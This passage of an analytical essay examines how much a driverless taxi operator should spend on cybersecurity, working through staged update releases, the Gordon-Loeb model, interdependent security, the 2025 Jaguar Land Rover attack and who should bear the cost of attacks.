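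But the first stage can also help an attacker, who can compare the update with the old software to find the flaw before the other cars receive it. AI makes this risk more serious. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model to reviewing and patching code after tests showed it could develop attacks.

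Exposure can be measured in car-days, the number of cars with the flaw multiplied by the number of days they have it. The table compares four ways of releasing the update, on the assumption that staff halt the release as soon as one car shows a fault.

| Release | Exposure after the fix is ready | Cars hit by a fault that appears at once | Chance of catching a fault that affects 1 car in 100 a day before every car has it |
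|---|---|---|---|
| All cars at once | 0 car-days | 1,000 | 0% |
| 20 cars, then the rest after an hour | 41 car-days | 20 | 1% |
| 20 cars, then the rest after a day | 980 car-days | 20 | 18% |
| 20 cars, 200 more after a day, the rest two days later | 2,540 car-days | 20 | 99% |

A small first group is enough to catch a fault that stops every car. The larger second group is meant to catch rarer faults, such as one that occasionally makes a car brake late.

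How long to wait before updating a whole fleet depends on the chance of an attack. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, 2 per cent of updates have a fault that stops cars immediately, and each car stopped by an update or an attack loses six hours. Updating every car at once would lose an average of 120 car-hours (0.02 × 1,000 × 6). Updating 20 cars first, and the rest only if those keep running, reduces this to 2.4.

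If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each day that someone attacks all the cars that still have the flaw, the three-day release adds about 15 car-hours (0.001 × 2,540 × 6). That is worth accepting to catch a rare braking fault. If criminals are already using the flaw and the daily chance is one in ten, the release adds about 1,500 car-hours. The company should then wait only an hour, which adds about 25. Even in an emergency, a one-hour wait is better than updating every car at once.

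The fleet accumulates most of its exposure before the release, 14,000 car-days in the 14 days it takes to prepare the fix. Preparing the fix three days sooner would avoid 3,000 car-days, more than the whole staged release adds.

### Watching, halting and retiring the fleet

The company should test its monitoring too. It can send a harmless forged message to a parked car each week and time how long staff take to notice. It should also investigate when a car stops sending reports, since an attacker may have silenced it.

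Sometimes the only safe response is to take every car off the road. The control centre needs one command that lets cars finish their trips and park, and another that stops them immediately if continuing would be more dangerous. Directing 50 cars a minute to parking places would take 20 minutes for the whole fleet but leave the roads clearer than stopping them all at once. Staff should practise with a few cars during a quiet hour, including with the mobile link switched off. At least two people who can approve a fleet-wide stop must be on duty whenever the taxis are running.

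Once the supplier's commitment to issue updates runs out, the company will have to find someone else to maintain the software or retire the cars. Before it sells or scraps a taxi, it should erase the car's secret keys and cancel its certificates.

### Signs of a defence that exists only on paper

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies can learn to satisfy an audit without improving their security, and want auditors to test the real defences as well as the documents. Anyone judging the taxi company should look for these warning signs:

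- The testers used only known attacks. The company should be able to name new ones that they designed after studying its defences, as the adaptive tests of language models did.
- Nobody on duty can stop the fleet. A written plan is weak evidence unless staff can give the date of the last drill and say how long the cars took to park.
- Suppliers are outside the test. The Jeep attack went through a mobile network and a supplier's radio, so a test of the carmaker's own parts alone would have missed it. The company needs a right to test suppliers' products and services in its contracts.
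- There is no money for later patches. If the security budget ends when the cars enter service, nobody has agreed to pay for a flaw that a researcher reports in year eight.

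## How much a company will spend on security, and how much society needs

The taxi company's board has to decide how much to spend on this work. Each extra euro usually buys less protection than the one before, so beyond some point more spending costs the company more than it saves. The company reaches that point sooner than the city would like, because much of the loss from an attack falls on other people.

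### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model of how much a company should spend on security in 2002. If the company spends nothing extra, its expected loss is v × L, where v is the probability of a successful attack and L is the loss from that attack. Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra spending, z, lowers the probability quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and never quite to zero. At the best budget, one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Managers can apply this in steps by asking whether the next $1 million would save more than $1 million, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model.

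The board applies the model to the worst of its three threats, the stolen login that stops the whole fleet, and puts the chance of this at 10 per cent a year. If each taxi earns €30 an hour after running costs and works 16 hours a day, the fleet earns €480,000 a day. The six-hour stoppage would cost only €180,000. But the service might stay closed for months, as Apollo Go's did in Wuhan, and 100 days without fares would cost €48 million. Towing, refunds and an investigation would bring the company's loss to about €50 million.

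In this example, other people lose a further €150 million, including drivers stuck behind the taxis, businesses that lose a day's trade, people hurt in collisions and patients whose ambulances arrive late. The company can ignore this external cost unless the law or a contract makes it pay.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, spending z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 2 per million euros, the first half-million euros halves the probability. The table shows what each further million would save.

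| Spending a year | Remaining risk | Saving to the company from the last million | Saving to everyone from the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 10% | – | – |
| €1 million | 3.33% | €3.33 million | €13.33 million |
| €2 million | 2.00% | €0.67 million | €2.67 million |
| €3 million | 1.43% | €0.29 million | €1.14 million |
| €4 million | 1.11% | €0.16 million | €0.63 million |

The company gains from the first million it spends on security but not from the second. If the board counted everyone's losses from an attack, the second and third million would be worth spending too.

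The exact figures come from minimising the total cost, which is the spending plus the expected loss that remains:

C(z) = z + vL/(αz + 1).

The cost stops falling when its slope, 1 − αvL/(αz + 1)², reaches zero. At that point (αz + 1)² = αvL, so

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

For the company's own loss of €50 million, αvL = 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 10. The square root of 10 is 3.162, so the best budget is (3.162 − 1)/2, or about €1.08 million. The remaining risk is 0.1/3.162, or 3.16 per cent. For the full loss of €200 million, αvL is 40 and its square root is 6.325. The best budget is then about €2.66 million, with a remaining risk of 1.58 per cent.

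When the company stops at €1.08 million, the next euro spent would save it one euro and other people three. Raising the budget to €2.66 million would leave the company €0.79 million a year worse off and everyone else €2.37 million better off. The shortfall therefore costs society as a whole about €1.58 million a year. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), described this kind of underinvestment as rational, since a company can underinvest without misjudging its own interests.

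The results depend on v, which is only an estimate. If its true value is 5 per cent, the company should spend €0.62 million, and if it is 20 per cent, €1.74 million. If AI doubled the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, the company would spend 61 per cent more, but the remaining risk would still rise from 3.16 to 4.47 per cent, so the public can become less safe even as security budgets grow.

### The 37 per cent rule

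Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of formulas. In both, the best budget was never more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended the result to many other formulas.

The taxi company expects to lose €5 million a year if it spends nothing on security, so the rule limits its budget to €1.84 million. The company's best budget of €1.08 million is well below that limit, but society's best budget of €2.66 million is above it. A board that applied the rule only to the company's own losses would therefore reject the amount society needs. Including external costs raises the expected loss to €20 million and the limit to €7.36 million.

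The rule also has exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best budget is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition can bring the figure close to 100 per cent.

The exceptions resemble threats that a company can remove almost completely for a fixed price. If a control system with no fleet-wide stop command cost €4.9 million, and each part of the work removed a proportional share of the risk, the company would do best to spend the whole €4.9 million, or 98 per cent of its expected loss. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of the original families describes a real defence. The 37 per cent rule is a reasonable first check where returns diminish steadily, but a board shouldn't use it to reject a complete fix.

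A more vulnerable system doesn't always warrant a bigger security budget. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the example of an invented appliance maker with several databases. Under the paper's formulas, a database worth $100 million with a 60 per cent chance of a breach gets $4 million, while an equally valuable one with an 80 per cent chance gets $3 million. The example assumes that early spending does more good in a weaker system, so the weaker database needs less money before further spending costs more than it saves.

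### When buyers can't judge security

We have assumed so far that the company knows what its money buys. In practice, two control systems can look the same in a sales demonstration even though only one would withstand an attack. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* explains the consequence using the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice this the price falls to $1,000.

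Like the owner of a good used car, a supplier of secure control systems can't charge extra for quality that buyers can't recognise. Secure design costs money, so the supplier can either raise its price and lose the sale or leave out the work.

Anderson found that certificates can make things worse instead of better when the seller pays for the evaluation, because the seller can look for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. Managers may also buy a product they know to be poor from a famous supplier, since nobody is likely to dismiss them for it. A large budget is therefore weak evidence of good security. In the 1990s American banks spent less on protecting cash machines than European banks did and suffered much less fraud. The American banks had to prove their case when a customer disputed a withdrawal, so they had a reason to spend the money well.

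Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars, arguing that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its defences as equally effective, however much it spent and however many incidents it had. The post acknowledges that the survey fits the used-car comparison too. The disagreement matters for the taxi company because a warranty makes an informed seller reveal what it knows, but if the seller knows nothing, the company has to rely on tests.

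AI agents make quality harder to judge. If the taxi company's agent answers 10,000 passenger messages a day, spending one minute checking each answer would take about 167 hours of staff time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking that work falls much less because it depends on people's time. Companies can then profit from using unchecked agents while other people bear part of the risk. The argument is theoretical, but the taxi company clearly has this incentive. A second AI system could check the answers cheaply, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the first.

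### The reward for launching early

Some markets strongly favour the first company to enter. Anderson gives three reasons why this happens in information technology: a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Companies in such markets have good reason to follow the rule "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

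Driverless taxis share some of these features. A larger fleet shortens waits, which attracts more passengers, and one company can copy its driving software to thousands of cars. If a security review delays the launch by a week and a rival takes those passengers, the company loses €3.36 million in earnings, about three times its annual security budget of €1.08 million. But passengers can switch between taxi apps in seconds, so an early lead may be worth less than it was in operating systems.

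Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies, using a formula for safety costs with the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. The competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each can win business from the others by reducing its own accident costs. The developer may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit from its safety work. If the taxi company rents its customer-service model, the developer's spending may therefore fall further short than the taxi company's. However, Tsoy deals with frequent, low-impact errors, and companies would have less to compete on when the risk is a rare attack on a whole fleet.

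### When one company's safety depends on another's

A company can also spend less on security because its neighbours' weaknesses would defeat its efforts. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) opens with the example of airline luggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but when the paper was published, only El Al also screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it.

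Two taxi companies would face the same problem if they connected their control centres to share traffic data, because an intruder in one could reach the other. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, applied here to the taxis, an unprotected company has a 20 per cent chance of an attack through its own systems and a 10 per cent chance of passing one on to its neighbour. An attack costs the victim €1 million, and a second attack causes no further loss. Protection costs €185,000 and stops attacks through a company's own systems, but not those that arrive through its neighbour. The table gives each company's spending plus expected loss.

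| | B buys protection | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A buys protection | A: €185,000; B: €185,000 | A: €285,000; B: €200,000 |
| A doesn't | A: €200,000; B: €285,000 | A: €280,000; B: €280,000 |

If B buys protection, A loses €185,000 if it also buys protection and €200,000 if it doesn't, so A should buy it. If B doesn't buy protection, A loses €285,000 with protection and €280,000 without, so A should not buy it. The same holds for B. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. In one, both companies buy protection and together lose €370,000. In the other, neither does and they lose €560,000.

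Protection is worth less to a company with an unprotected neighbour because the company may suffer the loss anyway. If the neighbour is protected, protection saves the company 20 per cent of €1 million, or €200,000. If the neighbour is unprotected, protection helps only in the 90 per cent of cases where no attack comes from the neighbour, so it saves €180,000. At a price between those two figures, each company needs only a credible promise that the other will buy protection. At a price between €200,000 and €280,000, both would be better off if both bought protection, but a promise isn't enough because each would save money by breaking it. Both will buy protection only if the costs change.

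The incentive gets much weaker in a large network, where an intruder who gets into one company can damage all the others. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computer networks, protection is worth €200,000 × 0.9ᵐ to a company with m unprotected neighbours. That is about €77,000 with nine unprotected neighbours and about €1,100 with 49.

By the same arithmetic, a few companies buying protection can make it worthwhile for the rest. If protection costs €100,000 and ten companies are connected, none will buy it first, because it is worth only €77,000 to a company acting alone. Once three have bought it, each of the other seven has six unprotected neighbours. Protection is then worth €106,000 to each of them, so they will want it too.

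The taxi company can also make itself less dependent on its neighbour. If treating messages from the other control centre as potentially hostile at its gateway cuts the chance of a passed-on attack from 10 to 5 per cent, protection becomes worth at least €190,000. At a price of €185,000, the company should buy protection whatever the neighbour does.

### Total effort, the weakest participant and the strongest

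How companies' security efforts combine depends on the type of defence. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to distinguish three cases. Security depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from all the builders' combined work, on the weakest participant if attackers can climb over the lowest point, and on the strongest participant if the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

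All three occur in the fleet's defence. Suppose a second, smaller taxi company uses the same driving software and would lose €10 million in a fleet-wide attack. The table applies the earlier formula to both companies, with the same v and α, and leaves out losses to the public.

| What decides security | Part of the defence | If each company decides alone | If they choose the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
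| Total effort | Searching the shared software for flaws | Large company €1.08 million, small company nothing; risk 3.16% | €1.23 million in total; risk 2.89% |
| Weakest participant | Guarding logins to a shared update server | At most €0.21 million each; risk 7.07% | €0.72 million each; risk 4.08% |
| Strongest participant | Writing a fix that both can install | Large company €1.08 million, small company nothing; risk 3.16% | €1.23 million by one company; risk 2.89% |

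Every hour that either company spends searching for flaws helps both. The large company has more to lose and does enough searching for its own purposes, so the small one can save its money, which economists call free riding. The software's supplier could probably find flaws most cheaply, but if it has little to lose, the taxi companies will end up doing the work instead.

The logins are a harder problem because an attacker will use whichever company's are less well guarded, so the large company gains nothing by guarding its own better than the small company guards its own. Both therefore spend only what suits the small company, and may spend even less if each expects the other to do so. The large company could pay for the small company's extra security and still be about €0.46 million a year better off.

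Varian shows that when costs differ between participants, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest participant. Having more companies search the same software for flaws should therefore help everyone, since the group is more likely to include one that can do it cheaply. But each extra supplier with a login to the update server could be the weakest point, so the taxi company should limit how many suppliers have one.

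Varian also considers an attacker who weighs costs against benefits. If defence is cheap relative to what it protects, and attack is expensive relative to what it gains, the defender spends just enough to deter the attacker. In the opposite case, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks continue. AI could move some fleets from the first case to the second by making attacks cheaper, unless it reduces the cost of defence as much.

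### Spending that moves the attack elsewhere

Companies can also spend too much on security. In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, Shavell (1991) compares iron bars on a window, which a burglar can see from the street, with a safe that the burglar finds only after breaking in. Both reduce what the burglar can take, but the bars may also send the burglar to the house next door. The owner counts that as a benefit, although the neighbour now faces the loss.

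Suppose a gang that demands ransoms has a 20 per cent chance each year of stopping one of two equally large taxi fleets, chosen at random. An attack would cost the fleet's owner €50 million, so each company has an expected loss of €5 million a year. A visible security measure costs €1 million a year and only diverts the gang to the other fleet. If one company buys it, that company's total cost falls to €1 million and its rival's expected loss rises to €10 million. The rival then buys it too, and the gang goes back to choosing at random. Each company's total cost is now €6 million, and the number of attacks hasn't changed.

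If the measure also made attacks less profitable wherever the gang went, some criminals might give up, and the money could be well spent. Shavell therefore finds that owners may spend either too much or too little on visible precautions. Each owner acting alone spends less on hidden precautions than the owners would choose together, because discouraging thieves in general mostly benefits other people.

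Shavell also separates losses to victims from losses to society. Stolen goods pass from one person to another, so the analysis counts the thieves' wasted effort as a loss to society, but not the theft itself. By that standard, a company that pays a €10 million ransom loses the money, but society does not. Even a group of companies acting together could then spend more on preventing ransoms than is best for society. Many people would reject an analysis that counts a gang's gains, and it leaves out the later crimes a ransom might fund. Blocked ambulances and injured passengers are losses to society whether or not the gang's gains are counted.

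Car tracking offers a test of how visible and hidden protection differ. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. American buyers hid it in cars of all kinds, with no sticker, so thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied its effect on thefts across whole areas. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, they found one fewer theft a year for every three devices in central cities. Most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought one.

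In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in certain new models and advertised which ones had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that the theft risk for those cars fell by about 55 per cent, but that a rise in thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states offset most of this reduction. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models sold there without Lojack. Thefts of other cars in the states with Lojack didn't change significantly.

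A car thief has to choose one car at a time, while an online attacker may be able to try every fleet in the city with little extra effort. Visible defences may therefore divert fewer attackers from a taxi fleet than from a parked car, and they are unlikely to divert a state that wants to stop one particular fleet. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to include diverted attacks, but a company using it still has to estimate how many attackers would go elsewhere.

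The taxi company could spend some of its money on protection that works more like a hidden Lojack, such as fake staff logins that trigger an alarm when anyone uses them. If several fleets did this without revealing which logins were fake, a criminal would have to be wary of using a stolen login at any of them.

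## What the evidence says about underinvestment

The economic models explain why a company might spend too little on security, but they don't establish whether companies do. If they do, we would expect attacks to cause heavy losses for people who had no say in the defences. We would also expect companies to omit measures that cost far less than the damage they would prevent, and to raise their security budgets only after a new rule or an attack.

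The most direct evidence of underinvestment is a company's failure to take a cheap measure it knew about. Other evidence is weaker. A company has a reason to underspend when some of the losses from an attack would fall on outsiders, but it may still spend enough in order to protect itself. A company that raises its security budget after an attack may be responding sensibly to new information about the danger.

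### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

At the end of August 2025, attackers got into the internal computer systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker. *JLR hack cost UK £1.9bn in 'most economically-damaging' cyber attack* (Williams, 2025) reports that dealers couldn't register cars on the day new number plates came into use. JLR (2025) reports that it first shut down all its systems worldwide. Its British factories, which normally build about 1,000 cars a day, stopped production for about five weeks and restarted in phases from 8 October.

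The attack hit the company's business systems and not its vehicles, so cars already on the road kept working. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of large incidents, left open whether the attackers had also reached the factories' control systems, but thought the early restart made serious damage there unlikely. The case is therefore good evidence of how losses spread from one company to others, but we can learn little from it about attacks that use machines to harm people.

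The Centre estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. In its model, each week without production cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. The total also includes JLR's repair costs and the losses of suppliers and dealers, but no losses outside the UK.

This estimate came early and may be too high. The Centre used information available on 17 October and assumed production would recover in a straight line until early January. On 14 November JLR announced production was already back to normal. If so, the same straight-line method would remove nearly four weeks' worth of lost production from the estimate, or about £400 million, before counting any savings to suppliers. The insurance industry funds the Centre (Sharecast News, 2025). Insurers benefit when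 companies worry about attacks, but they also need accurate figures to set prices.

More than half of the loss, at least £950 million by Williams's calculation, fell on JLR itself. The Centre's £1.9 billion figure covers every affected organisation, though Hodgson (2026), in *JLR’s Q2 results reveal recovery from costly cyber attack continues*, gives it as the group's own loss. Up to £950 million therefore fell on others, mainly suppliers. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one owner took out a personally backed loan to keep the business going.

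These external costs are large, but they are a smaller share of the total loss than in the taxi example, where outsiders bore three-quarters. If outsiders bore half, the taxi formula would justify a budget about 60 per cent larger than the one that suits the company.

### The loan guarantee and the recovery

On 28 September 2025 the British government announced it would guarantee a commercial loan to Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). In a statement to Parliament, a minister gave the risk to the supply chain as a reason (McDonald, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover*). JLR supported about 34,000 jobs directly and another 120,000 at its suppliers. The guarantee came from UK Export Finance, a government body that backs exporters and aims to do so at no net cost to taxpayers. It covered only part of the £1.5 billion loan, according to Westminster Brief.

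JLR had signed a separate £2 billion loan facility six days before the announcement. It also set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers earlier, when it scheduled production. The guaranteed loan was a reserve, and JLR had not drawn any of it by the end of June 2026. The profits and losses in this table leave out tax and exceptional items, which include the direct costs of the attack.

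| Quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Guaranteed loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | £4.9 billion | £485 million loss | Agreed in October |
| October–December 2025 | About £4.5 billion | £310 million loss | Undrawn |
| January–March 2026 | £6.9 billion | £458 million profit | Undrawn |
| April–June 2026 | £6.0 billion | £109 million profit | Undrawn |

In December 2025 a parliamentary committee considered who had benefited from the guarantee. Beyond the Vote (2025) reports that a minister had told the committee he did not know how many smaller suppliers had received money under it. JLR's accounts still listed the guaranteed loan as undrawn at the end of that month (JLR, 2026), which suggests that no smaller suppliers had received any of the loan. The guarantee may still have reassured lenders and suppliers, and the public carried part of the risk.

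The attack directly cost JLR £196 million in the first quarter and £64 million in the second. In May, JLR (2026) reported that its full-year profit had fallen from £2.5 billion to £14 million. It also blamed American tariffs, competition in China and the end of older Jaguar models, so the attack explains only part of the fall. In August, JLR (2026) reported that a fire at a supplier had held back the following quarter. Revenue for July to September 2026 was £5.9 billion, which Hodgson gives as 20.3 per cent more than in the quarter of the attack.

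In September 2026 JLR confirmed that it would cut about 4,000 jobs over two years. The reasons quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Plant strategies and job cuts* (2026) are competition, new technology and geopolitical uncertainty, so it would be wrong to count those job cuts as a cost of the attack.

### Whether JLR had neglected its defences

Public evidence on this point is thin. Claims Journal's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Deep Specter Research, a security start-up, told reporters it had found signs in June 2025 that hackers held working logins for JLR's internal systems. Replacing stolen logins is cheap, so JLR may have neglected an easy fix. But it is unclear whether JLR knew about the logins or whether the attackers used them, and the start-up gains from the publicity. The Cyber Monitoring Centre remarked that fewer technical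 details had emerged than is usual after such an attack.

JLR was investing in its IT before the attack. In 2023 it signed an £800 million deal with Tata Consultancy Services, which had managed much of its IT and security. According to Outlook Business' *JLR Hits Five-Year Low*, JLR has put more emphasis on resilient technology since the attack, but outsiders can't tell how much changed without its security budgets from before and after.

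The attackers' identity also affects how strongly the attack points to underinvestment. A loose group of criminals claimed it at first, but investigators now believe Russian hackers were behind it, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation. The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026) adds that investigators can't say whether the hackers worked for the Russian government. If they did, the case for public money is stronger, and the attack is weaker evidence that JLR spent too little, since few companies can keep out a determined state.

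### The sceptics' case

The best-known evidence that companies do not underinvest in security comes from Sasha Romanosky of RAND. Romanosky (2016) examined more than 12,000 incidents, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing, and found that a typical one cost a company about 0.4 per cent of its yearly revenue. The paper's abstract, as reproduced by Asia Growth Partners, puts the typical cost below $200,000, about the same as the company's annual IT security budget, so that level of spending does not look negligent.

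Higher estimates often come from surveys. According to Insurance Journal (2016), a 2014 Ponemon Institute report based on a survey of 314 companies put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million. That is more than 17 times Romanosky's figure, although part of the gap may be because a few huge losses can pull an average far above the typical case. Many of the available figures also come from businesses with something to sell. For example, a review of incident costs by CISA (2024) draws on studies by the security companies Kaspersky and Cisco and the law firm Baker Hostetler.

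*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012), written by Eli Dourado for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that many calls for regulation assert a market failure without proving one, and that external costs alone do not prove one. Suppose a filter costs the taxi company €100,000 a year and saves it €300,000, while saving other people €900,000. The company will buy the filter anyway, so the benefit to others is no reason to intervene. If the filter cost €500,000, the company would not buy it, and there would be real underinvestment. Anyone who claims underinvestment therefore has to identify measures that are worth their full cost to society but not to the company.

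Security also takes users' time, which budgets rarely include, as Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). If an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes every user more than one second a day to follow would use more time than it saved, even if it worked perfectly, so people who ignore it may be making a sensible choice.

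The sceptics can draw another argument from the JLR case. The company stood to lose almost £1 billion, so it already had a strong reason to protect itself. If it still did too little, it may have misjudged the risk rather than been indifferent to its suppliers. In that case, giving it better information about its weaknesses would do more good than making it pay for its suppliers' losses.

### Replies to the sceptics

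Romanosky counted what incidents cost the companies that suffered them. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, replied that this leaves out the cost to everyone else. We would expect a company's costs to be low where outsiders bear the losses. Romanosky's finding of low costs therefore suggests that many companies spend a reasonable amount to protect their own interests, but it can't settle whether they spend enough to protect society.

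Dourado is right about the burden of proof, but it also falls on anyone who says the market already provides enough security. They have to show that companies buy the measures that are worth their full cost. Private agreements absorbed some of the damage around JLR, through its bank loans and its payments to suppliers, but they did not protect the workers who lost pay.

Herley's argument is strongest against rules that burden millions of people, and much weaker for a taxi fleet. If 200 control-centre staff each spend five extra minutes a day on security checks, the company loses about 6,100 hours a year, or €183,000 at €30 an hour. The company's expected loss from the stolen-login attack is €5 million a year, so the checks are worth their cost if they reduce that loss by about 4 per cent. Many defences inside a car, such as a signature check on new software, take none of the passenger's time.

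### From data breaches to fleet-wide attacks

The typical cost of an attack is a poor guide to total losses when a few attacks cause most of the damage. Suppose that 999 incidents cost $200,000 each and one costs $2.5 billion, roughly the estimated cost of the JLR attack. The average is then $2.7 million, more than 13 times the typical cost, and the single large attack accounts for 93 per cent of the total. The US Council of Economic Advisers found a similar pattern in 2018 when it used falls in share prices to estimate losses. The average loss per event was $498 million, but the median was $15 million.

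JLR's loss was far from typical. Its revenue in the year before the attack was about £29 billion, so an incident costing 0.4 per cent of revenue would have cost it about £116 million. Its estimated share of the total loss was at least eight times that.

A fleet-wide attack can do a different kind of harm from a data breach, as well as more of it. After a breach, a company can warn customers and reset their passwords, but it can't undo a collision. The Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that the JLR attack had not endangered lives as earlier attacks on healthcare had. If someone took control of 1,000 moving cars, people could die within minutes, before staff had identified the cause. The losses would also fall on people such as pedestrians, who have no contract with the taxi company, whereas JLR's suppliers had chosen to do business with JLR and could have negotiated some protection in their contracts.

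There is almost no record of these attacks from which to calculate an average. Suppose 20 driverless fleets had each run for five years without an attack. If each fleet's true risk were 3 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attack in those 100 fleet-years (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a clean record that long is just about compatible with a 3 per cent risk. At that risk, the €200 million attack in the taxi example would have an expected cost of €6 million a year. This calculation also assumes that attackers will not become more capable, which is hard to believe given the recent progress of AI.

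The lack of data doesn't warrant unlimited spending. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify any budget, and Dourado's demand for proof is a useful check on that. The company should be able to name the attack path that each extra measure closes and what the measure would cost.

### Official findings and industry claims

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, and concluded that companies underinvest in cybersecurity. The Council works for the president, whose administration was making cybersecurity policy at the time. Its explanation of the incentives is sound, but the large total doesn't prove underinvestment, because preventing those losses might have cost even more. The estimate also draws on share prices, which mostly measure shareholders' losses, while the claim of underinvestment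 depends on losses to other people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, covers general-purpose AI. It warns that competition can push developers to release models quickly and do less testing and risk management. Many contributors work on AI safety and might benefit if governments funded more of it, while the governments backing the report also want successful AI industries. The warning is relevant to the language model that answers the taxi company's passengers, but it is not evidence about spending on brakes or control centres.

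The Internet Security Alliance, a US trade association, has long argued that companies buy the security that makes commercial sense, and that national security sometimes requires more. It wants government to close the gap with incentives instead of detailed rules. The admission that companies sometimes buy less security than the country needs is credible because it doesn't flatter the Alliance's members. But those members would receive the incentives, so they have a reason to describe the gap as a public expense rather than a cost of doing business.

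These bodies agree that companies have reasons to spend too little. None of them has measured the gap for autonomous machines.

### Where protection looks underfunded

The evidence of underinvestment is strongest for basic protections on products and servers, such as the ownership check missing at Unitree and the default password left in place at two car brands. The brands' operators fixed their systems within hours, so cost is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. But researchers look for failures, and nobody has counted how many makers had these protections in place.

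Limiting the damage to outsiders also looks underfunded. JLR's suppliers had too little cash to survive a long stoppage comfortably, and San Francisco's emergency staff had to move stalled taxis themselves. In both cases, outsiders paid for part of the recovery.

Repairs to older products are harder to judge. Alpine's decision not to patch its entertainment unit may have been reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell without knowing how much the patch would have cost and how many cars were at risk.

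The argument for spending more on defences against rare fleet-wide attacks still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on demonstrations by researchers. Companies seldom publish what they spend on securing a particular product, or report attacks that nearly succeeded. Better evidence would come from comparing security budgets before and after a new security rule, both at companies the rule covered and at similar companies it didn't. If spending rose only where the rule applied, and successful attacks then fell by enough to justify the cost, the evidence that companies had been underinvesting would be much stronger.

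## Making manufacturers, operators and insurers pay

A government can act without knowing exactly how much companies underinvest in security. It can make them pay for the harm an attack does to other people, set a security standard they must meet, or require them to buy insurance. None of these helps much unless it puts pressure on a company that could have stopped the attack.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

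Lawyers and economists who study accidents often start from the principle that the cost of a harm should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party can compare the price of prevention with the loss, and will pay for prevention when it costs less.

Suppose the taxis have a gateway chip that accepts unverified software, as the Jeep did. The carmaker could protect every car it sells by adding a signature check, for €200,000 of engineering work. The taxi company could instead fit its own firewall at €500 a car, or €500,000 for the fleet, but every other buyer would have to do the same. So the carmaker should pay for this fix. The taxi company should pay to guard against stolen staff logins, because it can give its 200 control-centre staff physical security keys at €50 each, or €10,000 in total, while the carmaker has no say in how those staff log in.

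| Party | What it can prevent most cheaply | What it can do little about |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Weak gateways, missing signature checks, badly designed safe stops | Careless staff at a fleet it doesn't run |
| Software supplier | Flaws in its own code, late patches | How the carmaker connects its software to the brakes |
| Taxi company | Stolen logins, late installation of updates, commands that can stop the whole fleet | Flaws it can't see or repair |
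| Private owner | Refused updates, unauthorised software | Almost everything else |

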